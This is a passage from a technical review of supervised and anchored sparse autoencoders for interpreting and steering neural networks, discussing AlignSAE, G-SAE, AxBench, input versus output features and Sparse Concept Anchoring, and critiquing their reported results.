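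*Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025), presented at NeurIPS, introduced G-SAE, the same group's extension of the method to several concepts. Each slot gets its own yes-or-no loss, so several slots can be active at once, which AlignSAE's softmax discourages. The concepts were toxicity, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of private information, such as names and phone numbers.

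Härle and colleagues also proposed a score for how far one feature alone represents a concept. It combines three quantities:

score = a × (d + g) / 2

Here a is the accuracy of the best single feature as a classifier. The quantity d is twice the drop in accuracy when that feature is removed and the next best is used instead, so a drop from perfect to chance counts as 1. The quantity g is 1 minus the average gain from adding more features. An existing unsupervised SAE for Llama 3 had a = 0.75, d = 0.10 and g = 0.79, which gives a score of about 0.33. Its best feature was fairly accurate, but another feature was nearly as good.

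The average score across the datasets rose from 0.27 for unsupervised SAEs to 0.52 for G-SAE. For all 26 concepts, the most informative feature was the slot assigned to that concept. An unsupervised SAE needed 41 features on average to match the accuracy of one slot, and over 750 for some kinds of private information. This is a fairer comparison than AlignSAE's effective counts because it measures how many features are needed to reach the same accuracy.

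In G-SAE, features outside a concept's reserved slot still carry information about that concept. The slots' average accuracy was 0.86, and after a slot was removed, the next best feature reached about 0.7, where chance is 0.5. For toxicity, accuracy fell only from 0.78 to 0.71. G-SAE has no counterpart to AlignSAE's decorrelation term, and Härle and colleagues suggest adding one.

The method also works on an SAE that is already trained. Adding labels at that stage gave higher scores than using them from the start, but worse reconstruction. In the private-information test, a measure of how well the reconstructions preserve the host model's predictions was 0.897, compared with 0.991 when labels were used from the start.

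Kulkarni and colleagues supervise only the concepts that an existing SAE lacks. To build their concept bottleneck SAE, they first score each existing feature on how closely its activity follows a nameable concept and how well it steers a larger model's output toward that concept. In the CLIP SAE, only 19% of features were above average on both scores. They keep the 30,000 features with the best combined scores, delete the rest, and add new features for the missing concepts on the user's list.

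The old features stay frozen while the new ones are trained with three objectives. First, the new encoder and decoder together have to make up for the reconstruction accuracy lost by the deletions. Second, the encoder learns to match the concept scores that a CLIP model gives each image, so nobody has to label the images by hand. Third, the decoder learns to produce reconstructed activations in which the encoder should find the same concepts that CLIP found in the image.

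The average score for following a concept rose from 0.154 to 0.244 in the CLIP SAE, but most of that gain came from deleting weak features, since the features that were kept averaged 0.238 alone. The supervised features scored higher, at 0.323, but there were only about 2,000 of them, and they were less effective for steering than the kept features. CLIP models supplied both the training targets and the evaluation scores, which could inflate the result. However, Kulkarni and colleagues used a larger CLIP model for the evaluation, and the improvement also held with several image-text models from other families.

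*Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues, February 2026) goes furthest in letting labels determine the code, and it removes the encoder. The researchers wrote about 1,500 prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 from a list of concepts such as "blond hair", "on horseback" and "coffee cup". Each concept has a block of ten numbers in the code. The block is zero if the prompt lacks the concept, and otherwise it holds the same ten learned values for every prompt. Training adjusts these values and a linear decoder to reconstruct each prompt's embedding, the numbers that the generator receives in place of the text. The loss needs no sparsity penalty because the labels determine which entries are zero.

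Since a concept's ten values never vary, its block always adds the same vector to the reconstruction. The method therefore in effect finds one vector per concept and describes every prompt as a sum of these vectors. El Harzli and colleagues tested it by changing brown hair to blond in settings where the training prompts had no characters with blond hair and blue eyes. They inspected more than 50 images, and the hair colour changed correctly in all of them, though other parts of the picture sometimes changed too. They acknowledge that hair colour may be an easy case. Without an encoder, the system can't detect concepts in a new embedding. El Harzli and colleagues describe a version with an encoder, but it still uses the labels to decide which entries may be active.

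*CASL* (2026) falls between naming and binding. It trains an SAE on a diffusion model's activations without labels, then uses labels to learn a linear map between some of the SAE's features and chosen concepts.

### What a slot shows about the host

Yang and colleagues caution that supervision produces the one-to-one match, which limits what diagonal accuracy can prove about GPT-2. Each slot is a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant, followed by a ReLU, and the binding loss is the standard loss for training a linear classifier. Perfect diagonal accuracy therefore shows much the same thing as a perfect linear classifier would, that flat boundaries can separate the concepts in the activations. On the two-relation task, Yang and colleagues trained a linear classifier directly, and it also reached about 100% accuracy.

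That standard is easy to meet. Suppose the activations form six tight clusters, one for each attribute. With six points in a 768-dimensional space, a flat boundary can almost always separate any group of them from the rest. One could then bind a slot to an invented concept, "birth city or employer", about as well as to "birth city", though nobody would take this as evidence that GPT-2 has such a concept. Training slots on arbitrary groupings like this would be an easy way to find out how much of a high score comes from supervision alone.

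A host might also build what looks like one concept out of reusable parts. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, describe activations as sums of pairs, each combining a content with a role. In "the actor will see the chef", "actor" goes with the role of subject and "chef" with the role of object. Leave out the verb, and write actor as (1, 0), chef as (0, 1), subject as (1, 0) and object as (0, 1). Multiplying each entry of a content by each entry of its role and adding up the pairs gives a grid:

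| | Subject | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | 1 | 0 |
| Chef | 0 | 1 |

A slot for "the actor is the subject" could detect the top left cell of the grid perfectly. Four such slots, one per cell, would look like four separate concepts, even though the grid is built from two contents and two roles. Zhang and McCoy show mathematically that this structure can produce both linear classifiers and SAEs. Classifiers they constructed from it performed about as well as classifiers trained in the usual way. For simple sentences of this form, their model explained over 90% of the variation in the activations of text-embedding models and over 60% in those of large language models. Clean slots are therefore compatible with at least two accounts of the host model, one in which it represents the concepts separately and one in which it combines contents with roles.

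In their first-letter study of Gemma 2 2B, Zhang and colleagues found that concepts and SAE features normally match many to many. This suggests that a one-to-one arrangement is less natural, but the evidence is indirect because an unsupervised SAE, too, can distort the host model's organisation.

Still, labels can't create information that the activation lacks. The same six labels that worked perfectly at layer 6 gave 0.238 at layer 0, and binding on the two-relation task failed early in GPT-2's training. Successful binding therefore shows where and when a concept becomes easy to read in the host model. Yang and colleagues had also fine-tuned GPT-2 on the questions that define the slots, which may have separated the attributes more sharply than they are in an ordinary language model. G-SAE used Llama 3 without such fine-tuning, on more varied text, and its slots were good but far from perfect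 classifiers.

Concepts without labels provide perhaps the best evidence that slots can pick up the host's own structure. *TaxoSAE* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) stacks several SAEs. The first has slots for specific concepts such as "cow", and those above it have slots for broader ones such as "mammal". Only the specific concepts have labels. If the first SAE gives cow a probability of 0.6, bat 0.1 and honeybee 0.3, mammal gets 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, which becomes the training target for the next SAE.

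Guo and colleagues then asked GPT-2 about animals that had no slot and had not appeared in the SAEs' training. For example, the SAEs had a slot for honeybees but none for beetles, yet questions about beetles still activated the "insect" slot. Across such tests, TaxoSAE identified the right group up to 37.9 percentage points more often than the comparison methods. The SAEs had no labels connecting beetles with insects, so the connection must have come from GPT-2's activations. But Guo and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-2 on questions about which animals belong to which group, so the fine-tuning may have created the structure that the slots picked up.

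## Whether a named or bound feature controls the transformer

A slot that fires on the right questions lets people read a concept from the host transformer, but it may still fail to control the host. Reading a slot uses the SAE's encoder, while steering uses the slot's decoder column. Training can produce an encoder that detects the concept without producing a decoder column that steers it, so researchers have to test control directly.

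### The swap test

Yang and colleagues tested AlignSAE's slots by asking GPT-2 about one attribute of a person and trying to make it answer about another. If h is the activation and v_j is the decoder column of the other attribute's slot, they replace h with

h′ = h + α v_j

where α sets the strength of the push. GPT-2's later layers then run as usual. A swap succeeds only if GPT-2 gives the exact value of the new attribute for the same person.

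When asked "What is Grace Wendy Rivera's work city?", GPT-2 answered "Electrical Engineering" if the team added the vector for major, "Blackstone" if they added the one for employer, and "Florida International University" if they added the one for university. All three are true of her. The vector for major is the same for all 1,000 people in the data, so it can't contain her major. It seems to change which fact GPT-2 looks up, and the later layers still have to find that fact. Lucky guesses are unlikely, since the data draw on 101 majors, 327 companies and 341 universities.

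At layer 6, across 1,000 examples, 54% of swaps succeeded at α = 1, 85% at α = 2 and 23% at α = 10. At layer 0, the best α gave only 4%. Swaps worked reliably only in layers 5 to 8, with α around 2. The slot may not have caused all the failures. Without intervention, GPT-2 answers every question in the training wording correctly but only 81% of those in unseen wording, and the published examples of swaps include both kinds.

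The paper's abstract reports a higher success rate, 94.8%. Two appendices repeat this number for the six-attribute task, but the paper never states which layer or value of α produced it. The highest rate in its tables is 84.7%, at layer 6 and α = 2. The text also names layer 6 as the best layer for swaps, and the appendix that defines the metrics gives 85% as the optimum. The 94.8% may come from another run or another set of questions.

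The main text and one appendix also describe the intervention differently. In the main text, it adds a vector to the existing activation, so the signal for the original attribute remains and competes with the new one. The appendix version sets the original slot to zero and the new one to α, then replaces GPT-2's activation with the SAE's reconstruction. This removes the competing signal but adds reconstruction error. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to try both versions.

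Most failed swaps still produced an answer of the right type. For example, when the team asked where Jesse Kian Tate went to college and pushed toward "major" at α = 10, GPT-2 answered "Geography" instead of the correct major, physical therapy. The answer had the right type in 116 of the 154 failures at α = 2 (75%) and 636 of the 766 at α = 10 (83%). But when successful swaps are included, the number of answers of the right type fell from 962 out of 1,000 at α = 2 to 870 at α = 10. Yang and colleagues take the higher share among failures to suggest that stronger pushes move GPT-2 to the right type more reliably, but that share rose because many swaps that had worked at α = 2 now produced the right type of answer with the wrong value.

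### Reading without control

Removing terms from AlignSAE's loss gives the best evidence that reading and control are different. Diagonal accuracy measures how often the right slot is the most active. The swap column gives the success rate at the α that worked best for each SAE.

| Loss terms | Diagonal accuracy, unseen wording | Successful swaps | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.912 | 84.7% | 2 |
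| No binding term | 0.167 | 5.3% | 0.1 |
| No decorrelation term | 0.689 | 4.6% | 10 |
| No answer term | 0.172 | 72.0% | 100 |

Without the decorrelation term, the slots still identify the attribute in most questions, at about four times the rate expected by chance. But they are useless for changing the answer, doing no better than slots trained without the binding term, which never had a fixed meaning.

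Yang and colleagues attribute this to leakage between the slots and the free features. The loss makes it fairly clear how that could happen. The binding, decorrelation and answer terms depend only on the slots' strengths, which the encoder computes, so only the reconstruction term trains the decoder. The labels therefore never directly train a slot's decoder column. If the free features already reconstruct the part of the activation that distinguishes birth-city questions from the others, the birth-city slot can still fire on those questions, but its decoder column has little left to reconstruct, and adding that column to the residual stream has little effect. Decorrelation discourages free features from rising and falling with the slot, which leaves that part of the reconstruction to the slot.

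In the last row, which omits the answer term, diagonal accuracy is near chance, but 72% of swaps succeed. This is possible because the experimenter chooses which decoder column to add, regardless of which slot was most active. For example, the birth-date slot might have strength 5 on every question, while each of the other slots rises from 0 to 3 on its own attribute. Birth date would then always be the most active slot, so diagonal accuracy would be 1/6. But the other five slots would still track their attributes, and reconstruction could still give them useful decoder columns. Yang and colleagues don't say whether something like this happened.

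The α of 100 in that row may not be as extreme as it looks, because the push is α times the decoder column, and nothing in the loss fixes the column's length. An α of 100 with a short column can give the same push as an α of 2 with a long one.

The table has one number per setting and doesn't show how much the numbers vary between training runs, which matters for a result as odd as the one in the last row. I expect the gap in the third row to appear again in repeated runs because it is large.

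### Two relations in a row

The two-relation task shows the same gap more starkly. The right slot was the most active every time at both steps, but only 7.86% of swaps produced the intended name, even at the best strength (α of about 50). An unsupervised SAE of the same size managed between 1.5% and 2.7%. The task has 60 possible names, so a random guess would be right about 1.7% of the time, and the unsupervised SAE did little better than that. (The main text puts AlignSAE's advantage at four times, while the appendix puts it at 2.9 times.)

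Yang and colleagues also tried steering with the linear classifier that identified the relations almost perfectly. Each relation has a vector of classifier weights, w. They subtracted the vector for the original relation and added the one for the new relation:

h′ = h − α w_old + α w_new

This worked less well than AlignSAE, even though the classifier was just as good at reading the relation.

A vector that is good for reading a concept can be a bad one to add. Suppose an activation is s(1, 0) + t(1, 1), where s is the strength of the concept and t is the strength of something unrelated. The vector (1, −1) reads s without interference from t, because its dot product with (1, 0) is 1 and its dot product with (1, 1) is 0. But adding (1, −1) to the activation raises s by 2 and lowers t by 1. To raise s alone, one has to add (1, 0). Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, apply this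 point from brain-imaging research to SAEs. They treat a feature's decoder vector as its representation of the concept, and its encoder weights only as a detector.

A better vector might not raise the success rate on the two-relation task. Yang and colleagues attribute the low rate to changing only one position in one layer, when GPT-2 works out the final name using attention to all the earlier positions. The task may also understate how well the swap works. In the paper's example, the supporting text contains only the facts needed for the original question, so after a swap GPT-2 might need a fact that the text doesn't give.

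### Steering with other bound features

Härle and colleagues designed SCAR to steer as well as detect. They scaled the reserved toxicity feature up or down while Llama 3 8B generated text, and reported that the text became more or less toxic without a loss of quality on standard benchmarks. This is a looser test than a swap, which has one correct answer, because many different changes to a text can lower its toxicity.

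Kulkarni and colleagues report that their concept bottleneck SAE improved steerability by 14.5% and interpretability by 32.1% on average over the original SAE. The averages cover vision-language models, which write text about images, and image generation. The features added with labels steered less well than the ones the team kept, so much of the gain in steering probably came from deleting features that steered badly.

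### Input features and output features

Unsupervised features aren't assigned meanings in advance, so a person who wants to steer with one has to choose it first. People usually pick a feature that fires on text about the concept. Arad and colleagues argue that this often picks the wrong kind of feature. Input features mainly track patterns in the text the model reads, while output features mainly affect the words it produces.

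To tell them apart, the team first lists the tokens that each feature promotes. They take the feature's decoder column, treat it as if it were the model's final activation, and see which 20 tokens the model would then favour most. Researchers call this trick the logit lens. The team then calculates two scores:

- The input score compares this list with the text that activates the feature. It takes the token with the strongest activation in each of 20 to 100 sentences and measures what share of those tokens are on the list.
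- The output score comes from an experiment. The model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," while the team strongly amplifies the feature. They then check the probability of the highest-ranked token from the list, multiply it by a factor that shrinks toward zero for low-ranked tokens, and subtract the same quantity without amplification.

If amplifying a feature raises "hair" from very unlikely to the most likely next token, with a probability of 0.8, the feature's output score is about 0.8. One feature in layer 22 of a Gemma 2 model came close to this example, with an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0. With the right amount of steering, the model continued "She saw" by describing a girl in the crowd whose hair was a mess. By contrast, a feature in layer 8 fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of nearly zero. Moderate steering had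 no recognisable effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary".

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features in every layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and near-zero output scores. Features in the last third tended to show the reverse, and those in between scored low on both. Few features scored high on both.

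Selecting features by output score made steering more effective. The team counted how many tokens from a feature's list appeared in each 20-token continuation. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores above 0.9. Dropping features at random made no difference. Part of the improvement comes from favouring later layers, whose features averaged about 0.8 before any filtering. The test is also somewhat circular, because it counts the same tokens that are used to calculate the output score.

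The output score could also miss some useful features because it is based on a fixed list of tokens. That suits "hair" but may not suit AlignSAE's university slot, which brings up a different university for each person. The calculation uses no human labels, so a high score shows only that a feature does something predictable. A person still has to decide whether that is the concept they wanted.

### AxBench and the case for simple baselines

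AxBench, a benchmark released in 2025, made many researchers doubt that SAEs were useful for steering at all. It tests how well a method can work a concept into a model's answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on fluency, on following the instruction and on including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

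Two answers that Jørgensen and Hansen obtained show how the scoring works. When asked how to say "good evening" in French, a model steered with an alcohol feature answered "Bonsoir" and then advised drinking responsibly. The answer got 1 for fluency, 2 for the concept and 2 for the instruction, so its overall score was 3 / (1/1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1.5. When asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, a model steered with a China feature wrote a guide to Beijing. The guide got 1 for fluency and 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so its overall score was 0.

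AxBench found that asking for the concept in the prompt worked best. Several other methods also beat SAEs, including LoRA, which fine-tunes the model through small added matrices; ReFT-r1, which learns a direction for each concept from examples; and difference in means, which takes the average activation on text with the concept minus the average on text without it. Arad and colleagues then repeated the SAE test on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with their own selection of features.

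| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, AxBench's result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, no selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, which is correct relative to AxBench's figures. But their own SAE results were already much better than AxBench's before they selected any features. At layer 31, AxBench's score was 0.140, while theirs was 0.387 without selection and 0.470 with it, so most of the gain came from other differences in the set-up. At layer 20, most of the gain came from selection. The filtered averages also seem to leave out concepts whose features failed the test, while the other methods' averages include all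 concepts.

Jørgensen and Hansen replied to AxBench in May 2026 with a different explanation, suspecting that many of the features had poor names. AxBench had taken its names from Neuronpedia, a public site where language models write the descriptions. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to the tags people gave their own posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, which covered subjects such as cooking, law and sports.

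The method counts a feature as predicting a tag for a post if the share of the post's tokens on which the feature fires is above a threshold. It scores the match with a version of F1 that corrects for how common each tag is, so that scores for a common tag like "baseball" and a rare tag are comparable. It keeps tags with at least 50 posts, requires an output score of at least 0.001, and takes the 50 best pairs of features and tags.

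They steered the instruction-tuned 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 at layers 17 and 32, using SAEs with about 131,000 features, of which only 10 or 11 are active at a time. If z is the feature's current strength and d is its decoder vector, their intervention amounts to

h′ = h + (α − z) d

which sets the feature to α and leaves the rest of the activation alone, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. They tried values of α from 100 to 575 and chose one for each feature by cross-validation, so the instructions used to choose α were not the ones used to score it. AxBench had used one value for all its features.

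On several forums, the selected features steered about as well as LoRA, which AxBench had scored at around 0.6. A random sample of 100 features with their Neuronpedia names did about as badly as AxBench had reported, which suggests that the choice and naming of features accounted for most of the difference. Prompting still scored higher overall, but SAEs nearly matched it on the rating for the concept alone. Tuning did not use layer 17 or four of the forums, so overfitting alone does not explain the result. The result may not extend to other models, since the same method failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

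The selection also made the task easier. AxBench took its concepts from the features' existing names, while the new concepts were mostly simple topics that many people write about. Prompting also improved on the new concepts. The result shows that an SAE contains features that steer well toward the topics they match. It is less useful to someone who needs to control a particular concept, because the SAE may have no good feature for it.

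Removing the output score from the selection made only a modest difference, which is surprising if input features and output features are as separate as Arad and colleagues found. The two results may be compatible, because the input score only checks whether a feature fires on the same tokens that it promotes. A feature that promotes "baseball" could have an input score of zero and still fire throughout posts about baseball, on words like "pitcher" and "inning", so matching features to the posts' tags would find it. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the number of active features in the SAE mattered little, although earlier work had suggested that interpretable features steer better mainly in very sparse SAEs.

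OpenAI got results closer to those of Arad and colleagues when it looked for features behind misaligned behaviour in a fine-tuned model. It compared the 100 features whose activation had changed most with the 100 whose attribution had changed most. Attribution estimates how much a feature contributes to a given output. More of the features chosen by attribution could steer the model away from misalignment, or steer a separate, aligned model toward it, and their average effect was larger. Selecting features by effect may matter more for behaviour like this than for topics such as baseball, where much the same words signal the concept and express it.

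### Damage to the rest of the output

Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with features "controlled damage" and think this makes it less useful in production. Their examples support this. When they steered with a dinosaur feature and asked for names for a YouTube channel about applying to graduate school, the model suggested "Jurassic Jigs" and "Dino-Mites". The automatic judge was too generous to this answer, scoring it 1.5 with full marks for following the instruction. It was too harsh elsewhere, giving a "Spain" feature no credit for making the model write a code comment in Spanish. In a small trial, Danish students gave some ratings that were more generous than the judge's, but the researchers found no clear evidence that the judge favoured one steering method over another.

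AlignSAE's evidence on side effects is weaker than it first appears. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 70 texts that GPT-2 generated, with and without steering, from openings such as "Once upon a time." In the six-attribute model, average fluency was 2.0 out of 5 without steering and 2.1 at α = 10, while coherence rose from 1.0 to 1.1. Yang and colleagues conclude that steering does not degrade the text, but coherence was already at the lowest possible rating without steering, so it could not have fallen. The two-relation model is a better test of fluency because its rating without steering was 4.0. The rating was still 4.0 at α = 10 and fell to 3.7 at α = 100, but there were only five unsteered texts for comparison.

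Steered text can be fluent but wrong. At α = 10, fluency in the six-attribute model held steady, but only 23% of swaps gave the correct answer. In the free-form samples, steering mostly changed the first few words. Steering toward "work city" made GPT-2 begin with "Dallas, TX" and then continue with an ordinary biography.

The team also measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would produce the same uncertainty as the model's predictions. Boosting the correct slot lowered perplexity by more than five orders of magnitude, to about 3,438 in the six-attribute task. That implies a starting value in the hundreds of millions, far worse than a uniform guess over GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A model that answers most of these questions correctly should not be that uncertain about its answers. The calculation may include the questions themselves,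 which the last stage of fine-tuning did not train GPT-2 to predict. Whatever the cause, it is hard to treat the drop as evidence of fluent output.

The size of the change matters for side effects as well as for success. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues found that turning SAE features down, but not off, removed concepts with the smallest increase in perplexity among the interventions they compared.

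## Anchoring a concept to a direction during training

The methods described so far fit an SAE to a trained network, so they depend on how training arranged its concepts. Sparse Concept Anchoring (SCA) instead shapes that arrangement during training.

Sandy Fraser developed the method in a series of posts in 2025, while moving from software consultancy to AI safety research. Fraser's *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering* (2025) describes the first version that worked, and *Side quests in curriculum learning and regularization* (2025) covers the failed experiments that preceded it. Fraser and Wielopolski published the refined version in the proceedings of a 2026 workshop on geometry in machine learning.

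### The case for anchoring early

Of the millions of features that SAEs found in Claude 3 Sonnet, only a small subset relate to safety. Fraser and Wielopolski conclude that a lab could choose in advance where to represent a handful of concepts and let training arrange the rest, which should do little harm to the model's performance.

The network is supposed to learn these concepts, including the harmful ones. In *Concept-anchored representation engineering for alignment*, a funding proposal on Manifund, Fraser expects that suppressing a concept during training would leave it more entangled with everything else. If the network instead learns the concept in a known and separate place, people can remove it later.

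The argument for starting early is that networks become harder to rearrange as they train. Fraser and Wielopolski cite work by Achille and colleagues on critical learning periods, when a network forms patterns of connections that are hard to reshape later. A researcher interviewed by Quanta Magazine (2025) said that little things early in training can push a model in a direction it can't recover from. Jesse Hoogland, who recommended Fraser's project to a funder and had previously employed him, is also concerned that harmful structure is hard to remove once a model has learned it. He also worried that Fraser might spend too long on toy systems before trying small language models.

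Fraser had a similar problem with colours. He first trained the autoencoder on only the six primary and secondary colours, then added the others in stages. In about a quarter of runs, the colours ended up in the wrong order, and the error began in the six-colour phase. The problem went away when he trained on all the colours from the start. This is decent evidence that early data can lock in a bad arrangement, at least in a tiny network. It doesn't show that an anchor added late would fail. One could test that by switching on the same anchor at different steps.

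### The terms of the loss

The full objective is

loss = L_task + λ_sep Ω_sep + Σ_k ℓ_k λ_k Ω_k

L_task is the network's ordinary loss, which for the colour autoencoder is reconstruction error. Each Ω is a regularizer with weight λ. The switch ℓ_k is 1 if regularizer k applies to the current example and 0 if it doesn't. Regularizers that pull activations toward a place apply only to labelled examples of the concept, while those that push activations away apply to every example.

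**Unit normalization** scales each code z to a vector ẑ of length 1, which keeps all the codes on a sphere. It is part of the architecture and has no loss term. In the 2025 version, Fraser tried to get the same result by penalizing any length other than 1, while a separate repulsion penalty pushed nearby codes apart in straight lines. The repulsion pushed codes off the sphere, and the length penalty pulled them back. With only six colours, the combined loss reached nearly 10,000, compared with about 1 without the repulsion. Fraser fixed this by basing the repulsion on angles, which moves codes along the sphere.

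**Separation** is that angular repulsion. For a batch of B examples,

Ω_sep = (1 / (B(B − 1))) Σ_{i≠j} (ẑ_i · ẑ_j)^100

The exponent makes the penalty very local. Two codes 8 degrees apart have a similarity of 0.99, and 0.99^100 is 0.37. At 18 degrees the similarity is 0.95 and the penalty is only 0.006. Without this term, codes tend to bunch up in a small part of the sphere, where an intervention on one concept would affect its neighbours. (As printed, the formula also penalises exact opposites as much as exact copies, since 100 is an even number.)

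**Anchor** pulls labelled examples toward the chosen direction v:

Ω_anchor = 1 − ẑ · v

It is 0 when the code points along v, 1 when it is perpendicular and 2 when it points the opposite way.

**Subspace** pulls labelled examples into a chosen set of dimensions D, by adding up the squares of all the entries outside that set:

Ω_subspace = Σ_{i∉D} ẑ_i²

Within D, the examples can go anywhere.

**Anti-anchor** pushes examples away from a direction, but only if they lie within 90 degrees of it:

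Ω_anti-anchor = max(0, ẑ · v)

**Anti-subspace** pushes examples out of a set of dimensions, in whichever direction they point along them:

Ω_anti-subspace = Σ_{i∈D} ẑ_i²

In this example, red's direction is (1, 0, 0, 0) and a colour has the code (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0), which already has length 1. The colour's anchor loss is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Its subspace loss for dimensions 1 and 2 is 0² + 0² = 0, and its anti-subspace loss for dimension 1 is 0.8² = 0.64. Its separation penalty against pure red would be 0.8^100, or about 0.0000000002, so the penalty would barely push the two codes apart. The table compares this colour with two others.

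| Term | (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) | On the anchor, (1, 0, 0, 0) | Opposite it, (−1, 0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor, toward red | 0.2 | 0 | 2 |
| Subspace, dimensions 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anti-anchor, away from red | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-anchor, away from red's opposite | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anti-subspace, dimension 1 | 0.64 | 1 | 1 |

Fraser and Wielopolski combine these terms in two ways. Their anchored networks use only the terms that pull. Red gets an anchor, and in some experiments vivid colours of every hue get a subspace. Other colours can still use red's dimension, and cyan tends to settle at its far end, so deleting the dimension damages cyan as well as red. To prevent this, their isolated networks keep red's anchor and add two terms that apply to every colour, anti-subspace on dimension 1 and anti-anchor at the point opposite red's anchor.

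Several of SCA's ideas are older. Center loss, a method from face recognition, learns a central point for each person and penalises distance from it. Concept Whitening rotates a layer's axes to line up with concepts, using a set of examples for each one. SCA differs mainly in that it fixes a concept's location beforehand and needs few labels. Fraser has since acknowledged a closely related method that the paper missed, gradient routing, which limits the parameters each example can update instead of shaping the activations.

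### The colour autoencoder and its labels

The anchored version of the colour network has a four-dimensional code, with one hidden layer of 16 units on each side. The isolated version has a five-dimensional code and two hidden layers of 10 units on each side.

The training colours form a grid of 512, with eight evenly spaced levels for each of red, green and blue. Training draws from the grid at random in batches of 64, for a total of 96,064 draws, so each colour comes up about 188 times on average.

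Whether a draw gets the label "red" is partly a matter of chance. For a colour with red, green and blue values r, g and b between 0 and 1, the probability is

p_red = 0.08 [r (1 − g/2 − b/2)]^8

Pure red has r = 1 and g = b = 0, so it gets the label 8% of the time and appears without it the other 92%. Colours close to red sometimes get the label too. Fraser and Wielopolski made the labels this unreliable to imitate the patchy labels that automated tools or crowdworkers might give to web text. The first version, in 2025, labelled pure red about half the time.

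They report 83 ± 8 red labels per run. Pure red accounts for about 188 × 0.08 = 15 of them, or less than a fifth. The same calculation for some other colours on the grid gives:

| Colour (r, g, b) | Chance of a label per draw | Expected labels per run |
|---|---|---|
| Pure red (1, 0, 0) | 8% | 15 |
| Red with a little green (1, 1/7, 0) | 4.4% | 8.3 |
| Slightly darker red (6/7, 0, 0) | 2.3% | 4.4 |
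| Orange (1, 4/7, 0) | 0.5% | 1.0 |
| Magenta (1, 0, 1) | 0.03% | 0.06 |

Adding up all 512 colours gives about 86 labels, close to the reported 83. So most of the anchoring signal comes from colours that are only nearly red, which is apparently good enough. All 60 training runs of each version produced the intended layout, though the isolated version varied more from run to run.

Training pulls near-reds toward the same point as pure red, but Fraser reports that they kept enough freedom to spread out in other dimensions, with light reds shifting toward white and dark reds toward black. The geometry allows this. For example, the points (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0, −0.6, 0) are equally close to red but 74 degrees apart.

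SCA needs labels for less than 0.1% of examples, counting each draw of a colour as a separate example. The same colours are drawn repeatedly, so by the formula roughly 30 of the 512 colours, or about 6%, get at least one label during a run. A language model sees most passages only once or a few times, so the 0.1% figure may not apply to language models. Fraser and Wielopolski limit the figure to their own setting and expect that more complicated concepts may need a larger share of labels.

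### Changing the weights during training

The λ weights change over the 1,500 training steps. In the isolated network, the anti-subspace weight starts high to clear dimension 1. The anchor becomes the dominant term at around step 200, and the anti-subspace weight is close to zero by step 750. The anchored network doesn't need a dimension cleared. Its terms that position concepts are strongest in the middle of training, then weaken so that training can focus on reconstructing colours. Its separation weight starts low and fades in the second half.

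Fraser and Wielopolski say that every experiment needed these schedules because they could not find fixed weights that worked well. The *Side quests* post says more cautiously that such weights either don't exist or are harder to find than a good schedule. This claim fits the evidence better, since failing to find fixed weights by hand doesn't show that none exist.

The formulas do suggest why fixed weights would be awkward in the isolated network. Let c be the similarity between pure red's code and the anchor, a the weight of the anchor term and s the weight of anti-subspace. Pure red gets the anchor term only when it has a label, which is 8% of the time, but it gets anti-subspace on every draw. Leaving aside reconstruction and separation, its average loss is

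0.08 a (1 − c) + s c²

which is lowest at c = 0.04 a/s. If the two weights are equal, the best place for pure red is at a similarity of 0.04, almost perpendicular to its own anchor. For red to sit on the anchor, a has to be at least 25 times s. That isn't impossible, but a labelled red turns up only about once every 18 batches, so the network would get a rare, violent pull toward the anchor and a steady push away from it in between. A schedule avoids this by letting one term finish most of its work before the other takes over. (The calculation assumes that both terms average over the whole batch, as the formulas imply. It also doesn't explain why the anchored network needed a schedule, since that network has no anti-subspace term.)

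The exact shape of the schedule seems to matter less. In an earlier version of the colour experiment, Fraser compared settings that changed smoothly with ones that jumped between phases. The jumps caused temporary spikes in the loss, but both schedules produced almost the same arrangement of colours.

One practical objection to SCA is the tuning it requires. In *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, the isolated network needed ten hand-chosen pairs of a training step and a weight across its three concept terms. Fraser thinks schedules for language models would be about as complicated, but that may be optimistic. He and Wielopolski tuned the weights by watching plots of the codes during training, which is much easier in four or five dimensions than in several hundred. Each additional concept also adds its own terms, and they list as an open question how many concepts a network can take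 before the terms interfere with each other.

The other practical objection is the extra computation. SCA adds little arithmetic to each step, but Fraser concedes that it made training longer and that 96,064 samples is a lot for such a simple network. He expects the overhead to be modest in large models, where the anchored concepts are a much smaller part of what the model learns, but the colour experiments can't test this.

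### Concepts that are not single directions

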